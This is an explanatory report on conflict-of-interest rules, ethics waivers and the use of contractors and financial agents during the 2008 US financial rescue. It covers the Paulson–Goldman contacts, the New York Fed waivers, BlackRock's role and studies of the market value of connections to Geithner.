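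An employee with a conflict must stay out of the matter unless an exemption or a waiver applies, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016). Selling the asset removes the conflict and lets the employee do the whole job. Small holdings are exempt, and the limit for shares at the time was $15,000, according to GAO. To grant a waiver, the official who appointed the employee must decide in advance and in writing that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the employee's work. The law bases this decision on the government's need for the person only for special government employees on advisory committees.

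### A recruit with $1 million of bank shares

Suppose a banker applies to join the team that ran the CPP. She owns $1 million of shares in a large bank that wants money from the programme, $10,000 of shares in a small bank, and a fund that tracks the whole stock market. The fund causes no difficulty and the $10,000 holding is under the limit, but the $1 million holding is a problem. If her job is to process applications from small banks, she can leave the large bank's application to a colleague. If her job is to set the terms for every bank, recusal would leave her little to do. She is also unlikely to get a waiver if the shares make up much of her wealth, so she has to sell.

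She paid $200,000 for the shares, so the sale produces a gain of $800,000. At the 15 percent federal rate that then applied to most long-term gains, she would owe $120,000 for the privilege of taking a government job. Congress created the certificate of divestiture to soften this. The president or the director of the Office of Government Ethics can issue one when the conflict rules make a sale necessary. The official then has 60 days to put the money into US government bonds or an approved diversified fund. Under the U.S. Code's *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements*, the calculation is:

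*gain taxed now = the smaller of (total gain) and (sale price − amount reinvested)*

| | No certificate | Certificate, reinvests $1 million | Certificate, reinvests $700,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain taxed now | $800,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Tax now | $120,000 | $0 | $45,000 |
| Gain left to tax later | $0 | $800,000 | $500,000 |

The certificate only postpones the tax. When she sells the new fund, she will owe tax on the old gain as well as any new one.

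The certificate had two weaknesses in an emergency like that of 2008. Special government employees cannot get one, so an expert who comes for a few months may have to pay the tax at once. It also does not help someone whose shares have fallen. If the banker's shares had dropped from $200,000 to $60,000 in the crash, she would have no gain to defer, and she would object to selling because the price might recover. GAO reported that OFS lost some candidates to conflict screening, and these weaknesses may help explain why.

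### Paulson's promise to avoid Goldman

Paulson faced the banker's problem on a much larger scale when Bush nominated him in 2006. He was Goldman's chief executive and owned a large stake in the firm, which the Office of Government Ethics determined he would have to sell. He planned to put part of the proceeds into government bonds, because putting it all into shares would have been too risky. But a law dating from 1789 forbids the Treasury Secretary to buy or sell such bonds, and a secretary who breaks it loses the job. The Justice Department's *Divestiture of Stock and Purchase of Government Bonds* (2006) concluded that he could buy the bonds after the president signed his commission but before he took the oath of office. The department reasoned that without tax relief at that stage, some people might refuse to serve.

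Paulson had sold his Goldman shares, so he would not gain in 2008 if the rescue pushed up their price. But he kept his Goldman pension, as federal law allows, so he still had a modest interest in the firm's survival.

Talking Points Memo's *Interesting Reading* describes the eight-page ethics agreement that Henry Paulson signed in 2006. He promised that for as long as he was secretary he would take no part in matters in which Goldman was a party or represented one, unless authorised under the federal ethics rules. The ordinary federal rule about former employers lasts only one year. He also promised to stay out of matters that directly affected Goldman's ability to pay his pension, unless he got a waiver or an exemption applied. He wrote that these steps would let him avoid "even the appearance of a conflict of interest".

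The agreement worked only while the Treasury had little reason to deal with Goldman in particular. After Lehman failed, officials feared that Morgan Stanley would fail next, followed by Goldman. Paulson asked Treasury and White House lawyers to release him from the agreement. On 17 September 2008, the White House counsel, Fred Fielding, decided that the pension was too small an interest to affect Paulson's work. *Hiring Experts and Giving Ethics Waivers* (Wechsler 2009) reports that the Treasury separately reasoned that the government's need for him outweighed concerns about appearances. The Treasury's approval is less reassuring than the White House's because the Treasury's lawyers worked for Paulson and were judging his request.

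### Twenty-four calls in six days

The New York Times obtained Paulson's calendars and published its findings in August 2009, and The New Republic quoted the details. At 9:40 a.m. on 16 September, the day the government announced the rescue of AIG, Paulson took a call from Lloyd Blankfein, his successor as Goldman's chief executive. The next day he called Blankfein at 9:10 a.m. and 12:15 p.m., before his ethics waiver arrived between 2:30 and 3 p.m. The two men spoke three more times that day. On 18 September Paulson's first call from the office, at 6:55 a.m., was to Blankfein.

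From 16 to 21 September 2008, Paulson spoke 24 times to Lloyd Blankfein, the head of Goldman Sachs, and 12 times to John Mack, the head of Morgan Stanley, which was in greater danger than Goldman. Paulson's calendars for 2007 and 2008 also show 26 conversations with Blankfein before the ethics waiver. Half of them were in August 2007, when an important market for short-term lending was seizing up. That month Paulson spoke six times to the head of Lehman, four times to the head of JPMorgan and twice to the head of Merrill Lynch. The calendars leave out calls from his mobile and home telephones.

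Paulson's spokeswoman, Michele Davis, confirmed the September conversations but denied that he had meant to help Goldman. She said he needed to follow the markets and deal with a loss of confidence in the last two big investment banks, according to Lawder and Wohl's *Paulson, Goldman CEO spoke often in heat of crisis*. She compared the critics to people who think firefighters save a skyscraper for the sake of one person inside. A Goldman spokesman said the calls had covered Lehman's troubled London business and the money markets. At a July 2009 hearing (House Oversight Committee, *Bank of America and Merrill Lynch*, 2009), Paulson answered angry questions about his conflicts by saying he had kept within his ethics guidelines. He also told Congress that "it would have been wrong" to recuse himself, according to Channel 4's *Paulson and Goldman Sachs*.

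The calls don't prove that Paulson broke his written promise. The agreement barred him from taking part in matters involving Goldman, but it didn't bar him from phoning its chief executive for news. The New York Times reported that he had also promised to avoid any substantive contact with Goldman executives, but Talking Points Memo could not establish when or where he had done so. The calendars show when the two men spoke, but not what they said.

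The timing of the AIG decision is a more serious problem for Paulson's defence than the number of calls. Goldman received nearly $13 billion through the rescue, more than any of AIG's other trading partners. Paulson told Congress that he had no role in the Federal Reserve's decisions about those payments. But people who attended the meetings of 13 and 14 September told the New York Times that he had played a major part in the talks about rescuing AIG, and that the participants knew the loan would be used to pay Goldman and others. Columbia Journalism Review's *NYT Details Paulson/Goldman Contacts* (2009) concluded that his denial might be technically true but hid the larger truth. In *Testimony by Henry M. Paulson* (2010), Paulson said he had strongly supported the rescue and still thought it correct.

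Paulson's agreement could not do what he had said it would, whether or not the AIG loan counted as a matter involving Goldman. If it did count, his waiver came four days after the talks began. If it didn't, because AIG was the borrower, his promise had never covered the decision that mattered most to his old firm. The written rules dealt mainly with his pension, which was probably the least important of his ties to Goldman after 32 years there.

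### Jester's contract

The rules constrained Dan Jester even less, because he was exempt as a contractor. He reportedly kept his Goldman shares while he worked on the AIG rescue. Davis, who was also Jester's spokesperson, told the New York Times that he had followed an ethics plan to avoid conflicts with all his shareholdings, according to ProPublica. The newspaper's sources did not say how large his Goldman holding was, and the published accounts do not explain what the plan required.

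Such a plan probably could not have worked unless he stayed out of any discussion of AIG's payments to Goldman, and the documents the newspaper described suggest he took part in those discussions. Whether or not his shares influenced his advice, an employee with more than $15,000 of Goldman shares would probably have had to sell them, leave the work to someone else or get a written waiver, which others could at least have examined.

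The legal difference between Jester and an employee was also rather small. Under the Justice Department's test, an officer must be formally appointed, do federal work, and be supervised by a federal official. Jester was doing federal work for Paulson, so he apparently lacked only the formal appointment. The Treasury issued conflict guidelines for TARP's contractors in January 2009, four months after the AIG rescue began.

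### Waivers at the New York Fed

The New York Fed had written its code of conduct for its traditional business of supervising banks, lending to them and trading with securities dealers. The code specifically barred employees from owning certain investments in banks, but not investments in some of the other companies the Fed began to rescue in 2008. GAO found this gap in its 2011 audit. Section 208 still applied, so employees could not work on a rescue that affected their own shares unless they had a waiver or exemption.

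The bank's ethics office received 12 disclosures from employees who held securities connected with the emergency programmes, and it told four of those employees to sell. GAO also examined several waivers that the bank granted between September 2008 and March 2010. Most of the waivers involved shares in firms that had received help, including AIG, Citigroup, Bank of America, JPMorgan and General Electric, and the employees generally kept their shares.

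On 19 September 2008, three days after the Federal Reserve Board authorised the AIG loan, Geithner approved a waiver for a senior official who owned shares in AIG and General Electric and was involved in decisions about both. The shares made up less than 5 percent of the official's financial holdings, and the AIG part was very small. The bank's chief ethics officer argued that the official's work was critical and warned that selling the shares might break securities law, because the official now had confidential information about the companies. The ethics officer also warned that a sale might look improper if the Fed's actions then moved the share price. The waiver let the official give advice but left final decisions to Geithner.

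The holding was probably too small to have changed anyone's judgement. But the reasons against selling would apply to almost anyone whose conflict was discovered after the secret work had begun. Once officials know that a rescue is coming, they can no longer safely sell, so a waiver becomes the easy option. The bank could have avoided having to choose between a sale and a waiver if it had barred such investments earlier.

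GAO noted that, under federal guidance, granting a waiver in a controversial or sensitive matter may be unwise, but it did not judge whether these waivers were right. AIG was one of the most controversial matters of 2008. GAO urged the Federal Reserve to consider these cases when it revised its codes of conduct. The Fed's staff replied that nobody can predict which companies will need help in the next crisis. This is a fair objection to a fixed list of companies, but the New York Fed had already partly addressed the problem. In the autumn of 2008 it banned staff from making new investments in certain nonbank companies. For its programme to buy companies' short-term debt, it required the staff to disclose related holdings and banned them from trading in the participants' securities until 90 days after the programme ended.

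### Stephen Friedman's two boards

Stephen Friedman, a former chairman of Goldman, joined the New York Fed's board of directors in January 2008 and became its chairman. He also sat on Goldman's board and owned Goldman shares. This was allowed at first because the Fed did not supervise Goldman. But he held one of the three seats that the Federal Reserve Board fills to represent the public, and Board policy bars those directors from owning shares in bank holding companies. He became ineligible when Goldman became a bank holding company on 21 September.

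Friedman explained in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2012) that the Board could either waive the rule or ask him to resign. The New York Fed requested a waiver in October, without consulting its full board of directors. According to GAO's *Federal Reserve Bank Governance* (2011), the New York Fed argued that the problem was unforeseen, that its board already had one vacancy and that a new chairman would be hard to find in a crisis. Another reason arose in November, when Geithner was about to leave for the Treasury and Friedman, as chairman, would lead the search for his successor.

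The Board took until 21 January 2009 to approve a one-year waiver. When Friedman asked about the waiver in December, the New York Fed's general counsel told him to treat the eligibility rules as suspended. While the waiver was pending, he acquired more Goldman shares through an automatic purchase plan, and neither the New York Fed nor the Board knew. He resigned on 7 May.

GAO found no evidence that reserve bank directors took part in decisions to create the emergency programmes or approve borrowers, so Friedman's shares mattered less to the rescue than Jester's. But the case for keeping Friedman was weaker. The New York Fed needed a chairman to run a search, which did not require rare knowledge of Goldman, and it had four months to make his waiver conditional on buying no more shares. A director of the Minneapolis reserve bank who owned less than $100,000 of Merrill Lynch shares received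 a waiver in similar circumstances and sold them anyway. The Federal Reserve Board later adopted a formal policy for directors whose shares unexpectedly become a problem, and the New York Fed now requires its directors to discuss a waiver before it goes to the Board.

### Obama's pledge

On 21 January 2009, his first full day in office, Obama signed Executive Order 13490, which required full-time political appointees to sign an ethics pledge. For two years they had to stay out of matters involving specific parties that were directly and substantially related to a former employer or client. Recent lobbyists also had to avoid the issues on which they had lobbied and could not join an agency they had lobbied in the previous two years. The pledge also limited what appointees could do after leaving.

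The director of the White House budget office could waive the pledge in writing if a strict reading would defeat its purpose or if a waiver served the public interest, which explicitly included urgent economic circumstances. Obama's administration almost immediately used a waiver for William Lynn, a former lobbyist for the defence contractor Raytheon, who became deputy secretary of defence. A rule for emergencies needs some way to make exceptions, although critics saw this one as proof that the pledge was weak. It matters more whether officials have to put their reasons in writing and whether others can read them.

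The pledge would not have solved the best-known problems of the previous autumn. It did not cover contractors, so Jester could still have worked on AIG. Paulson took office in July 2006, so its two-year ban would have expired two months before Lehman failed. Even his own stricter promise was not enough. The pledge did cover counsellors and other political advisers who did not need Senate confirmation and had previously been constrained mainly by the ordinary ethics rules.

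### Keeping the expert without the conflict

A rule that excludes everyone with ties to a failing firm may also exclude the people who understand it, but even an honest adviser can still be wrong in a way that favors his own firm. Treasury officials without Wall Street backgrounds told The New Republic that the department needed Wall Street alumni to get through such a crisis, because the others did not know enough about the big firms' balance sheets. The magazine accepted this but argued that Paulson was hearing mostly Goldman's view of the world, even if Blankfein's motives were pure.

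The need for expertise is a much weaker reason to accept a conflict of interest when the conflict is a shareholding. Jester would have known just as much about insurance and banking after selling his Goldman shares. The Treasury could have made the sale a condition of his contract and would have lost his help only if he refused. An adviser can't sell friendships or a career at one firm, so for those ties the government has to choose between losing some knowledge and accepting some risk of bias.

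In each of the main cases, permission came late or the law did not require it.

| Person | Interest | First important event | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulson | Goldman pension and his promise to avoid the firm | Talks on rescuing AIG, 13–14 September 2008 | 17 September 2008 |
| Senior New York Fed official | AIG and General Electric shares | AIG loan, 16 September 2008 | 19 September 2008 |
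| Friedman | Goldman shares and board seat | Goldman becomes a bank holding company, 21 September 2008 | 21 January 2009 |
| Jester | Goldman shares, reportedly | AIG rescue, September 2008 | None required |

Early disclosure would have helped most with the conflicts over shares. A recruit who learns of a conflict before starting work can sell without inside information, apply for a certificate of divestiture, or turn down the job while the agency still has time to find someone else. By January 2009 the Treasury was asking candidates about conflicts as early in recruitment as it could. An agency could also screen likely recruits before an emergency. But early disclosure cannot reveal every conflict, since neither Friedman nor the New York Fed could have known in January 2008 that Goldman would become a bank holding company.

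Published waivers are more useful for the most senior officials, whom the government cannot easily replace. Section 208 lets the public request a copy of a waiver, but only people who know the waiver exists can ask for it. Paulson's became widely known 11 months after he received it. GAO recommended in 2011 that the reserve banks disclose directors' waivers as appropriate. But immediate publication can be dangerous. On 17 September 2008, a notice that the Treasury Secretary needed permission to deal with Goldman might have started a run on the firm. The New York Fed similarly worried that a public resignation from its board by Lehman's chief executive might hasten Lehman's collapse. Publishing every waiver after a fixed delay of perhaps a month or two would avoid most of this danger and still let Congress ask questions while the official was in office.

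The New Republic proposed a similar rule for conversations, under which Congress or an independent board would obtain the records of officials' talks with former colleagues, and the officials would have to show they had not favoured their old firm. The magazine admitted that officials might become too cautious about seeking information, but thought they would more likely replace some calls to old colleagues with calls to other people. That would have been clearly better than making 24 calls to Blankfein and 12 to Mack.

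Limiting appointees' duties to avoid conflicts works well for staff below the most senior level. An expert on mortgage securities can price them without choosing which bank gets the money, and a colleague can handle matters involving the expert's former employer. The New York Fed used a weaker limit when it let an official with a conflict advise on AIG but not make decisions. A trusted specialist's advice may settle a question in practice, so this limit gives real protection only if the person deciding also hears from someone without the conflict. For Paulson, narrower duties would have been nearly useless in the week after Lehman failed, because he could not have worked on saving Morgan Stanley while ignoring what its failure would do to Goldman, his former firm.

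## Hiring firms instead of individuals

The Treasury and the Federal Reserve bought much of their specialist help from firms, which could put whole teams to work within days. Firms had larger conflicts of interest than most individuals because they had clients and investments across the financial system and could not give them up to work for the government. The government tried to manage these conflicts with contract terms and barriers inside the firms, but it relied heavily on the firms to report their own problems.

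### Contractors and financial agents

The Treasury could hire a firm in two legal forms. One was a procurement contract, which agencies use to buy goods or services, including legal advice, under a federal rulebook of more than 1,900 pages. The rules normally require open competition, but an agency may invite bids from just a few firms when the need is urgent. A contractor may not do "inherently governmental" work, which means exercising the government's own powers.

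The Treasury appoints financial agents under financial agency agreements, which it has used since the 1860s. An agent must be a financial institution and can perform government functions. It owes the government a duty of loyalty, so it may not profit at the government's expense. Procurement rules do not apply, so the Treasury has almost complete freedom in choosing an agent.

The Congressional Oversight Panel's *Examining Treasury's Use of Financial Crisis Contracting Authority* (2010) explains that the courts had limited agents to inherently governmental work. The rescue law may have removed that limit, but no court had tested whether it did. The Treasury officials in charge of agents told the panel that they had never considered whether a task was inherently governmental. They asked instead whether the task involved managing public assets and whether it needed a firm with a duty of loyalty.

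Contracts and agency agreements gave the public about the same amount of information. By the end of January 2009 the Treasury was posting both on its website, but it did not publish subcontracts or task orders, the later instructions that contain the details of the work under many contracts. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request records from federal agencies, does not oblige contractors or agents to release anything. Readers of one published legal contract could not have known that the small Oklahoma City firm that won it passed about 80 percent of the work to Cadwalader, Wickersham & Taft, a large New York law firm.

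### Eight days to choose a custodian

On 6 October 2008, three days after the rescue law passed, the Treasury posted a notice on its website asking for a custodian to hold TARP's assets and manage its cash. Firms had until 8 October to reply. According to GAO, the Treasury received 70 proposals, ten of which met its minimum requirements. It invited three institutions to submit formal proposals and present in person, and on 14 October it chose Bank of New York Mellon for a three-year term. When the Treasury switched from buying mortgage assets to buying bank shares, it amended the agreement instead of starting again.

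The law did not require competition for this job, so the Treasury could have hired a bank without considering others. It held a competition anyway, which shows that an agency can compare several suppliers even in a crisis, at least for a standard service. Staff can't have studied 70 proposals closely in six days, but they could quickly rule out firms that were too small or had never done the work.

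The firm that won the custodian contract was also joining the Capital Purchase Program, and on 28 October the Treasury bought $3 billion of its preferred shares. The Treasury later told the panel that it would never hire a TARP recipient to manage TARP assets, because no safeguard could resolve the conflict of interest. It considered a TARP recipient acceptable as a custodian because a custodian makes no investment decisions.

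This distinction is reasonable, because a bank that keeps the records of its own shares has little room to change what it owes. The bank's original announcement had also mentioned pricing and valuing assets, which would have been more troubling, but by 2010 it had done only custodial work. Excluding every recipient would also have ruled out the country's largest custodian banks, which were all among the first nine to join the programme.

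The bank's fee for looking after the CPP shares was small:

*annual fee = 0.0015% × average value of the shares, at the price the Treasury paid*

On the $194 billion of shares that the Treasury had bought by late January 2009, this comes to about $2.9 million a year.

### Ninety-six arrangements

By 30 September 2010 the Treasury had made 81 procurement contracts and 15 financial agency agreements for TARP, worth a total of $436.7 million, or about 0.1% of the money TARP eventually paid out. The table shows the largest, as reported by the Congressional Oversight Panel.

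| Firm | Main work | Form | Value (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae | Running the mortgage modification programme | Agent | $126.7 |
| Freddie Mac | Checking compliance with that programme | Agent | $88.9 |
| Bank of New York Mellon | Custodian | Agent | $28.5 |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | Internal controls | Contract | $25.8 |
| Morgan Stanley | Selling the Treasury's Citigroup shares | Agent | $23.6 |
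| AllianceBernstein | Managing investments | Agent | $22.4 |
| Cadwalader | Legal work, mostly on the car industry | Contract | $21.9 |

These totals leave out money that some firms earned. Deutsche Bank, a subcontractor, managed the public sales of the warrants that banks had given the Treasury. The sales totaled $5 billion, and Deutsche Bank and the other banks involved received $110 million in commissions, slightly more than the value of all 81 procurement contracts.

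Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accounted for almost half of the $436.7 million. Fannie Mae alone had 600 people working on TARP, while the Treasury had about 220. The Treasury picked the two companies in February 2009, five months after the government took control of them. The Treasury argued that nobody else could run a national mortgage programme at short notice, but it does not seem to have examined any alternatives.

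The panel doubted that the companies had the capacity to do the work themselves. Freddie Mac hired 26 subcontractors, who received more than half of what the Treasury had spent on its agreement. Fannie Mae published incorrect figures on how many borrowers had defaulted again after receiving help, and outside analysts found the mistake before the Treasury did. The companies also did business with the mortgage servicers they were supposed to direct and check. Both companies worked at cost, which kept the price down but gave them no profit to lose if they did badly.

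The Treasury did better at getting bids for its ordinary contracts. By value, it awarded less than 1 percent of them without any competition, and almost half through an urgent process in which it approached only a few firms. For its first legal contract, it asked six firms for offers and received two.

The Reserve Banks spent more on firms and used less competition to choose them. From 2008 to 2010 they paid firms $659.4 million under 103 contracts, and 74 percent of that went to the ten largest contracts. GAO found that they had awarded eight of those ten without competition, mainly because of urgency. The New York Fed, which awarded nearly all of the contracts, is not bound by federal procurement rules. Its own policy allowed noncompetitive awards but included no instruction for staff to seek as much competition as time allowed, or to end such contracts when the emergency was over. The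 bank did negotiate lower fees on some large contracts.

More than three-quarters of the contract money went on rescues of single firms. In its programmes for whole markets, the Fed bought or lent against assets that met set conditions, so it mainly needed help processing transactions. To rescue Bear Stearns or AIG, it had to assess large collections of unusual assets, and GAO reports that the Reserve Banks had too few staff who could do this. The Fed's emergency loan to AIG alone required 19 contracts worth $212.9 million.

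Urgency is a good reason to skip competition when a rescue has to be ready by Monday morning, but not to keep the same firm for years without asking for other bids. The New York Fed also avoided depending on one supplier by appointing four investment managers, with the same duties and pay, when it began buying mortgage securities on a huge scale.

### BlackRock's three portfolios

BlackRock, one of the world's largest investment managers, did the best-known work of this kind. The New York Fed set up three companies, all named Maiden Lane, to buy assets that private investors would not take, and chose BlackRock to manage them. The first bought assets as part of the $30 billion Bear Stearns rescue, and the other two bought assets tied to AIG.

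| Company | What it bought | BlackRock's fees (millions) | All firms' fees (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maiden Lane | Bear Stearns' mortgage-related assets | $107.6 | $158.4 |
| Maiden Lane II | Mortgage securities from AIG's subsidiaries | $24.1 | $27.9 |
| Maiden Lane III | Complex securities that AIG had insured against default | $50.0 | $57.0 |

The Reserve Banks paid BlackRock $181.7 million, more than a quarter of what they paid all outside firms. But the quality of its judgement mattered more than its fees, because a 1 percent error in valuing the Bear Stearns assets would have amounted to $300 million.

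BlackRock invested clients' money in the same markets. An employee who knew that the Fed was about to sell a security could have sold it first for those clients, or advised the Fed to keep securities whose price the clients wanted to support. In 2009, while BlackRock was advising the Fed on what to do with troubled mortgage securities, the Treasury selected it as one of nine managers of funds that would buy such securities with public and private money.

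BlackRock's main protection against this was an information barrier. It did the Fed's work in a separate advisory business, whose staff were not supposed to share what they learned with colleagues who traded for clients. Bank of New York Mellon described its own barrier in detail to the Congressional Oversight Panel. The bank let employees see TARP information only if they needed it, restricted access to the files, and kept a list of securities in which it limited trading. The TARP staff sat apart from the asset managers, signed confidentiality agreements, disclosed their interests every quarter, and faced limits on their personal trading.

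A barrier like this can stop a trader from reading the Fed's plans. It is much less effective with executives who run both sides of the firm, and employees who change jobs still take what they know with them. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the panel that putting people in a different building did not seem adequate.

### The conflict rule for firms

The rescue law required the Treasury to write rules on conflicts of interest. The Treasury issued brief guidelines on 6 October 2008 and a binding regulation, 31 CFR Part 31, on 21 January 2009. It then had to renegotiate its early contracts to include the new regulation.

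The regulation covers contractors, financial agents and their subcontractors. An organisational conflict exists when a firm has an interest or relationship that would make a reasonable person question its objectivity. A personal conflict exists when an individual or their close relative has such an interest. The regulation forbids both unless the Treasury waives the conflict or the firm takes steps to neutralise it. If the conflict is organisational, the Treasury has to approve the firm's plan for doing so.

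Suppose a law firm wants to advise the Treasury on a loan to a carmaker that the firm also represents. The firm has to disclose the relationship and might propose using separate lawyers and files for each client. The Treasury can accept this, demand more, or hire someone else. If it accepts, the firm must follow the plan, report regularly and disclose any new conflict. Treasury staff received about 40 questions a month from firms about such conflicts.

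Cadwalader was in roughly this position. It was the Treasury's lead law firm for the car rescue, and General Motors and Ally were also its clients. The Treasury said that Cadwalader did no TARP-related work for either company. The firm said that the two companies and a third TARP recipient together supplied less than 1 percent of its revenue. If these statements were accurate, the firm had little financial reason to favour General Motors. But the panel could not check them thoroughly, because the Treasury declined to ask the firm for more detail on how much its various clients mattered to it.

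Auditors repeatedly encountered this reliance on the firms' own word. In December 2008 GAO found that six of the Treasury's first eight firms had reported actual or possible conflicts, usually because their clients might receive TARP money. Two firms' plans for handling conflicts promised little more than an "open dialog" or good faith if one arose, and two others did not explain how the firms would tell the Treasury about one. Treasury officials admitted that they might not find out if a firm concealed a conflict, but believed that the penalties would deter concealment.

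By 2010 the Treasury had five employees reviewing conflicts of interest across all 96 arrangements. It visited its financial agents each year to test a few of their procedures, and it had turned down some contractors because of conflicts. The panel praised these efforts but found that the Treasury still got most of its facts from the firms. The panel's chapter on conflicts discusses what could go wrong and does not identify any firm that misused the Treasury's information, but this is only mildly reassuring because the panel had no independent source of facts either.

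The New York Fed's controls were looser. It wrote protections into its contracts but had no written guidance on which ones to include. It generally let firms rely on their existing company-wide policies instead of requiring a plan specific to the Fed's work, though it sometimes asked for extra controls. GAO also found that the New York Fed made some of its first on-site checks as late as 12 months into a contract.

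A year's delay matters because confidential information loses its value quickly. In November 2008 a trader could have made a lot of money from knowing which securities the Fed would buy the following week. An inspector arriving in November 2009 could have had a weak barrier repaired, but could not have undone earlier leaks and might have struggled to work out who knew what. Most of the Treasury's early task orders lasted between two weeks and six months, so that work would have ended before a check at 12 months. An agency in a hurry could sign the contract first and inspect the barrier within a few weeks.

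### What a firm offers that an employee does not

Hiring firms was clearly faster than hiring individuals. The Treasury signed its first law firm on 10 October 2008 and had accountants under contract by 18 October, when OFS had hardly any permanent employees. A firm also comes with computers, support staff and colleagues who already know how to work together. The Treasury had no trading desk, and building one for a temporary programme would have made little sense. Officials told the panel that they were more likely to use a firm when they expected a job to last less than six months.

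Firms cost more per hour than individual hires. Cadwalader charged the Treasury $525 for a partner and $287.50 for an associate, well below its normal rates. At that rate, a partner who worked 1,800 hours a year would cost $945,000, several times the salary of any Treasury official. But the hourly rate also covered offices and support staff, and the Treasury could stop paying when the work ended. Hiring a firm therefore makes financial sense for six weeks of specialised work but not for several years of routine work.

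The early contracts also gave firms little reason to economise. Most of the Treasury's first task orders paid for hours worked plus materials, since nobody knew how much work there would be. Such contracts need close supervision, but the Treasury had too few trained people to provide it. It gave the job to senior officials, some of whom had no training in managing contracts. Although the Treasury needed fewer employees because it hired firms, it needed more people who could supervise contractors.

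An official can give an employee new instructions at any time, whereas a firm's duties depend on its contract. Officials have even less control when the firm hires subcontractors. The Treasury had to approve subcontractors, but it did not hold copies of their contracts and mostly relied on the main firm to supervise their work.

Firms are also harder for outsiders to question. When the Congressional Oversight Panel invited Cadwalader to testify in September 2010, the firm declined, saying that testifying would make it difficult to protect the legal privilege of the Treasury and the firm's other clients. Lawyers do have a duty to keep clients' secrets, but a Treasury official would not have had other clients to protect.

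When a contract ends, the firm's employees take most of what they learned with them. The panel complained that neither the firms nor the Treasury had published accounts of what had worked, which the next group of officials would need. An agency can keep more of this knowledge by having its own staff work beside the firm's and by retaining the models and data, but it needs to write both terms into the original contract.

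The New York Fed hired BlackRock again in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the markets. It chose the firm without holding a competition, to manage purchases of corporate bonds and commercial mortgage securities. The bank's contracting rules had changed since 2008. According to GAO, new guidelines in 2013 directed Reserve Banks to consider their options in the time available and to record their efforts to promote competition. The New York Fed's own policy, revised that August, limited the length of emergency contracts and recommended a clause letting the bank end them early.

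BlackRock also had less discretion in 2020 than when it managed Bear Stearns' assets. The Fed published the terms of each lending programme, and its officials told GAO that the Reserve Banks could not approve transactions outside them. But the Fed also bought shares in exchange-traded funds that held bonds, and BlackRock managed some of the largest. The firm agreed to give up its fees on the Fed's holdings, which removed its most direct gain, though the purchases could still make its funds more attractive to other investors.

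The Fed's return to BlackRock suggests that it had not fully developed the firm's skills itself in the intervening 12 years. That may have been sensible, because BlackRock's other clients paid to keep its staff and systems ready, while the Fed would have had to pay for its own through a decade in which it seldom needed them. But a central bank that expects to depend on one firm in every crisis can negotiate with several beforehand, agree on fees and conflict-of-interest rules, and inspect their information barriers.

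## Whether ties to Wall Street changed decisions

Economists and auditors have studied share prices, which banks received TARP money, and the terms of individual rescues, because ethics waivers and phone logs can't show whether a decision would have been different without a tie to Wall Street. Banks with political connections were probably more likely to get TARP money. The evidence that investors expected Geithner's acquaintances to gain from his appointment is weaker than it first appeared. Neither the main studies nor the audits have shown that a recruit from Wall Street steered money to a former employer.

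Critics of the rescue often did not distinguish between three claims: that officials did favours for particular firms, that some firms had better access to officials, and that officials shared an outlook that favoured finance in general. Proving a favour requires evidence that a firm with a connection got better treatment than a similar firm without one, or a document in which an official gives the connection as a reason.

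Access is easier to prove than influence. Calendars and phone records, such as those of Paulson's calls to Blankfein, show who could reach an official, but not whether the conversation changed a decision.

A shared outlook is the hardest kind of influence to test. Officials who think the economy depends on the big banks will be generous to all of them, so comparing one bank with another will not reveal the influence. A critic has to find a policy that was legal, practical and less generous to finance, and show that officials dismissed it without good reason.

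### Investors and Geithner's acquaintances

At about 3 p.m. on Friday 21 November 2008, news leaked that Obama would nominate Geithner as Treasury Secretary. *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) uses the leak to estimate how much investors thought a connection to Geithner was worth.

They measured connections to Geithner in three ways. They searched his calendar from January 2007 to January 2009 for meetings with executives of financial firms, and found 34 with Citigroup, more than with any other firm. They used a website that maps relationships among prominent people to find directors and executives who knew him personally or served on the same nonprofit boards. Citigroup again had the most, with nine. They also counted every financial firm headquartered in New York City as connected, since Geithner was likely to see more of those firms'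 executives.

The researchers then calculated each firm's abnormal return, the part of a change in its share price that the movement of the whole market does not explain:

*abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)*

Here α is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and β measures how strongly the share moves with the market. The researchers estimated both from the 250 trading days that ended 30 days before the leak. Suppose a bank has an α of zero and a β of 1.4. The S&P 500 rose 6.5 percent on Monday 24 November, when Obama officially announced the nomination, so the bank's shares should have risen 9.1 percent. If they actually rose 15 percent, the abnormal return was 5.9 percent. A cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

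The government rescued Citigroup on the Sunday between the leak and the announcement. The rescue could have lifted the shares of similar banks regardless of what investors thought of Geithner, so the researchers dropped the 10% of firms whose shares had moved most closely with Citigroup's. This was sensible, but it left only 12 firms with calendar meetings and eight with personal ties in the main regressions.

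The best-known estimates compare each connected firm with a weighted group of unconnected financial firms whose combined share returns had moved in the same way before the leak. Wells Fargo, for instance, made up 30 percent of Bank of America's comparison group. In the last hour of trading on Friday, just after the leak, the difference in returns between connected firms and their comparison groups was too small to distinguish from chance. By Monday's close, the firms whose executives had met Geithner had gained about 6 percent relative to their comparison groups, and after ten trading days they had gained about 12 percent. Firms with more than two meetings gained more than those with one or two.

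Geithner's nomination came into doubt on 13 January 2009, when the Senate Finance Committee disclosed that he had failed to pay more than $34,000 in taxes while working for the International Monetary Fund. Over the next four trading days, the shares of firms that had met him did 7.9 percentage points worse than other firms' shares. They did better than the others on the fifth day, when The Wall Street Journal predicted that the Senate would confirm him. The reversal supports the idea that investors valued the connection, but it is weaker evidence than the November gains, because the pattern weakened when the researchers adjusted for market movements and some of their regressions had the opposite sign.

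Acemoglu and colleagues tested whether the firms Geithner knew gained simply because investors thought he was competent and those firms had the most to gain from a competent Treasury Secretary. The gains mostly remained after the researchers allowed for how far each firm's shares fell in the week after Lehman's bankruptcy, how they responded to the October plan to buy bank shares, and how many mortgage securities the firm held. The same was true when the researchers left out the stress-tested banks or counted only meetings from 2007, before Geithner was dealing with the worst of the crisis.

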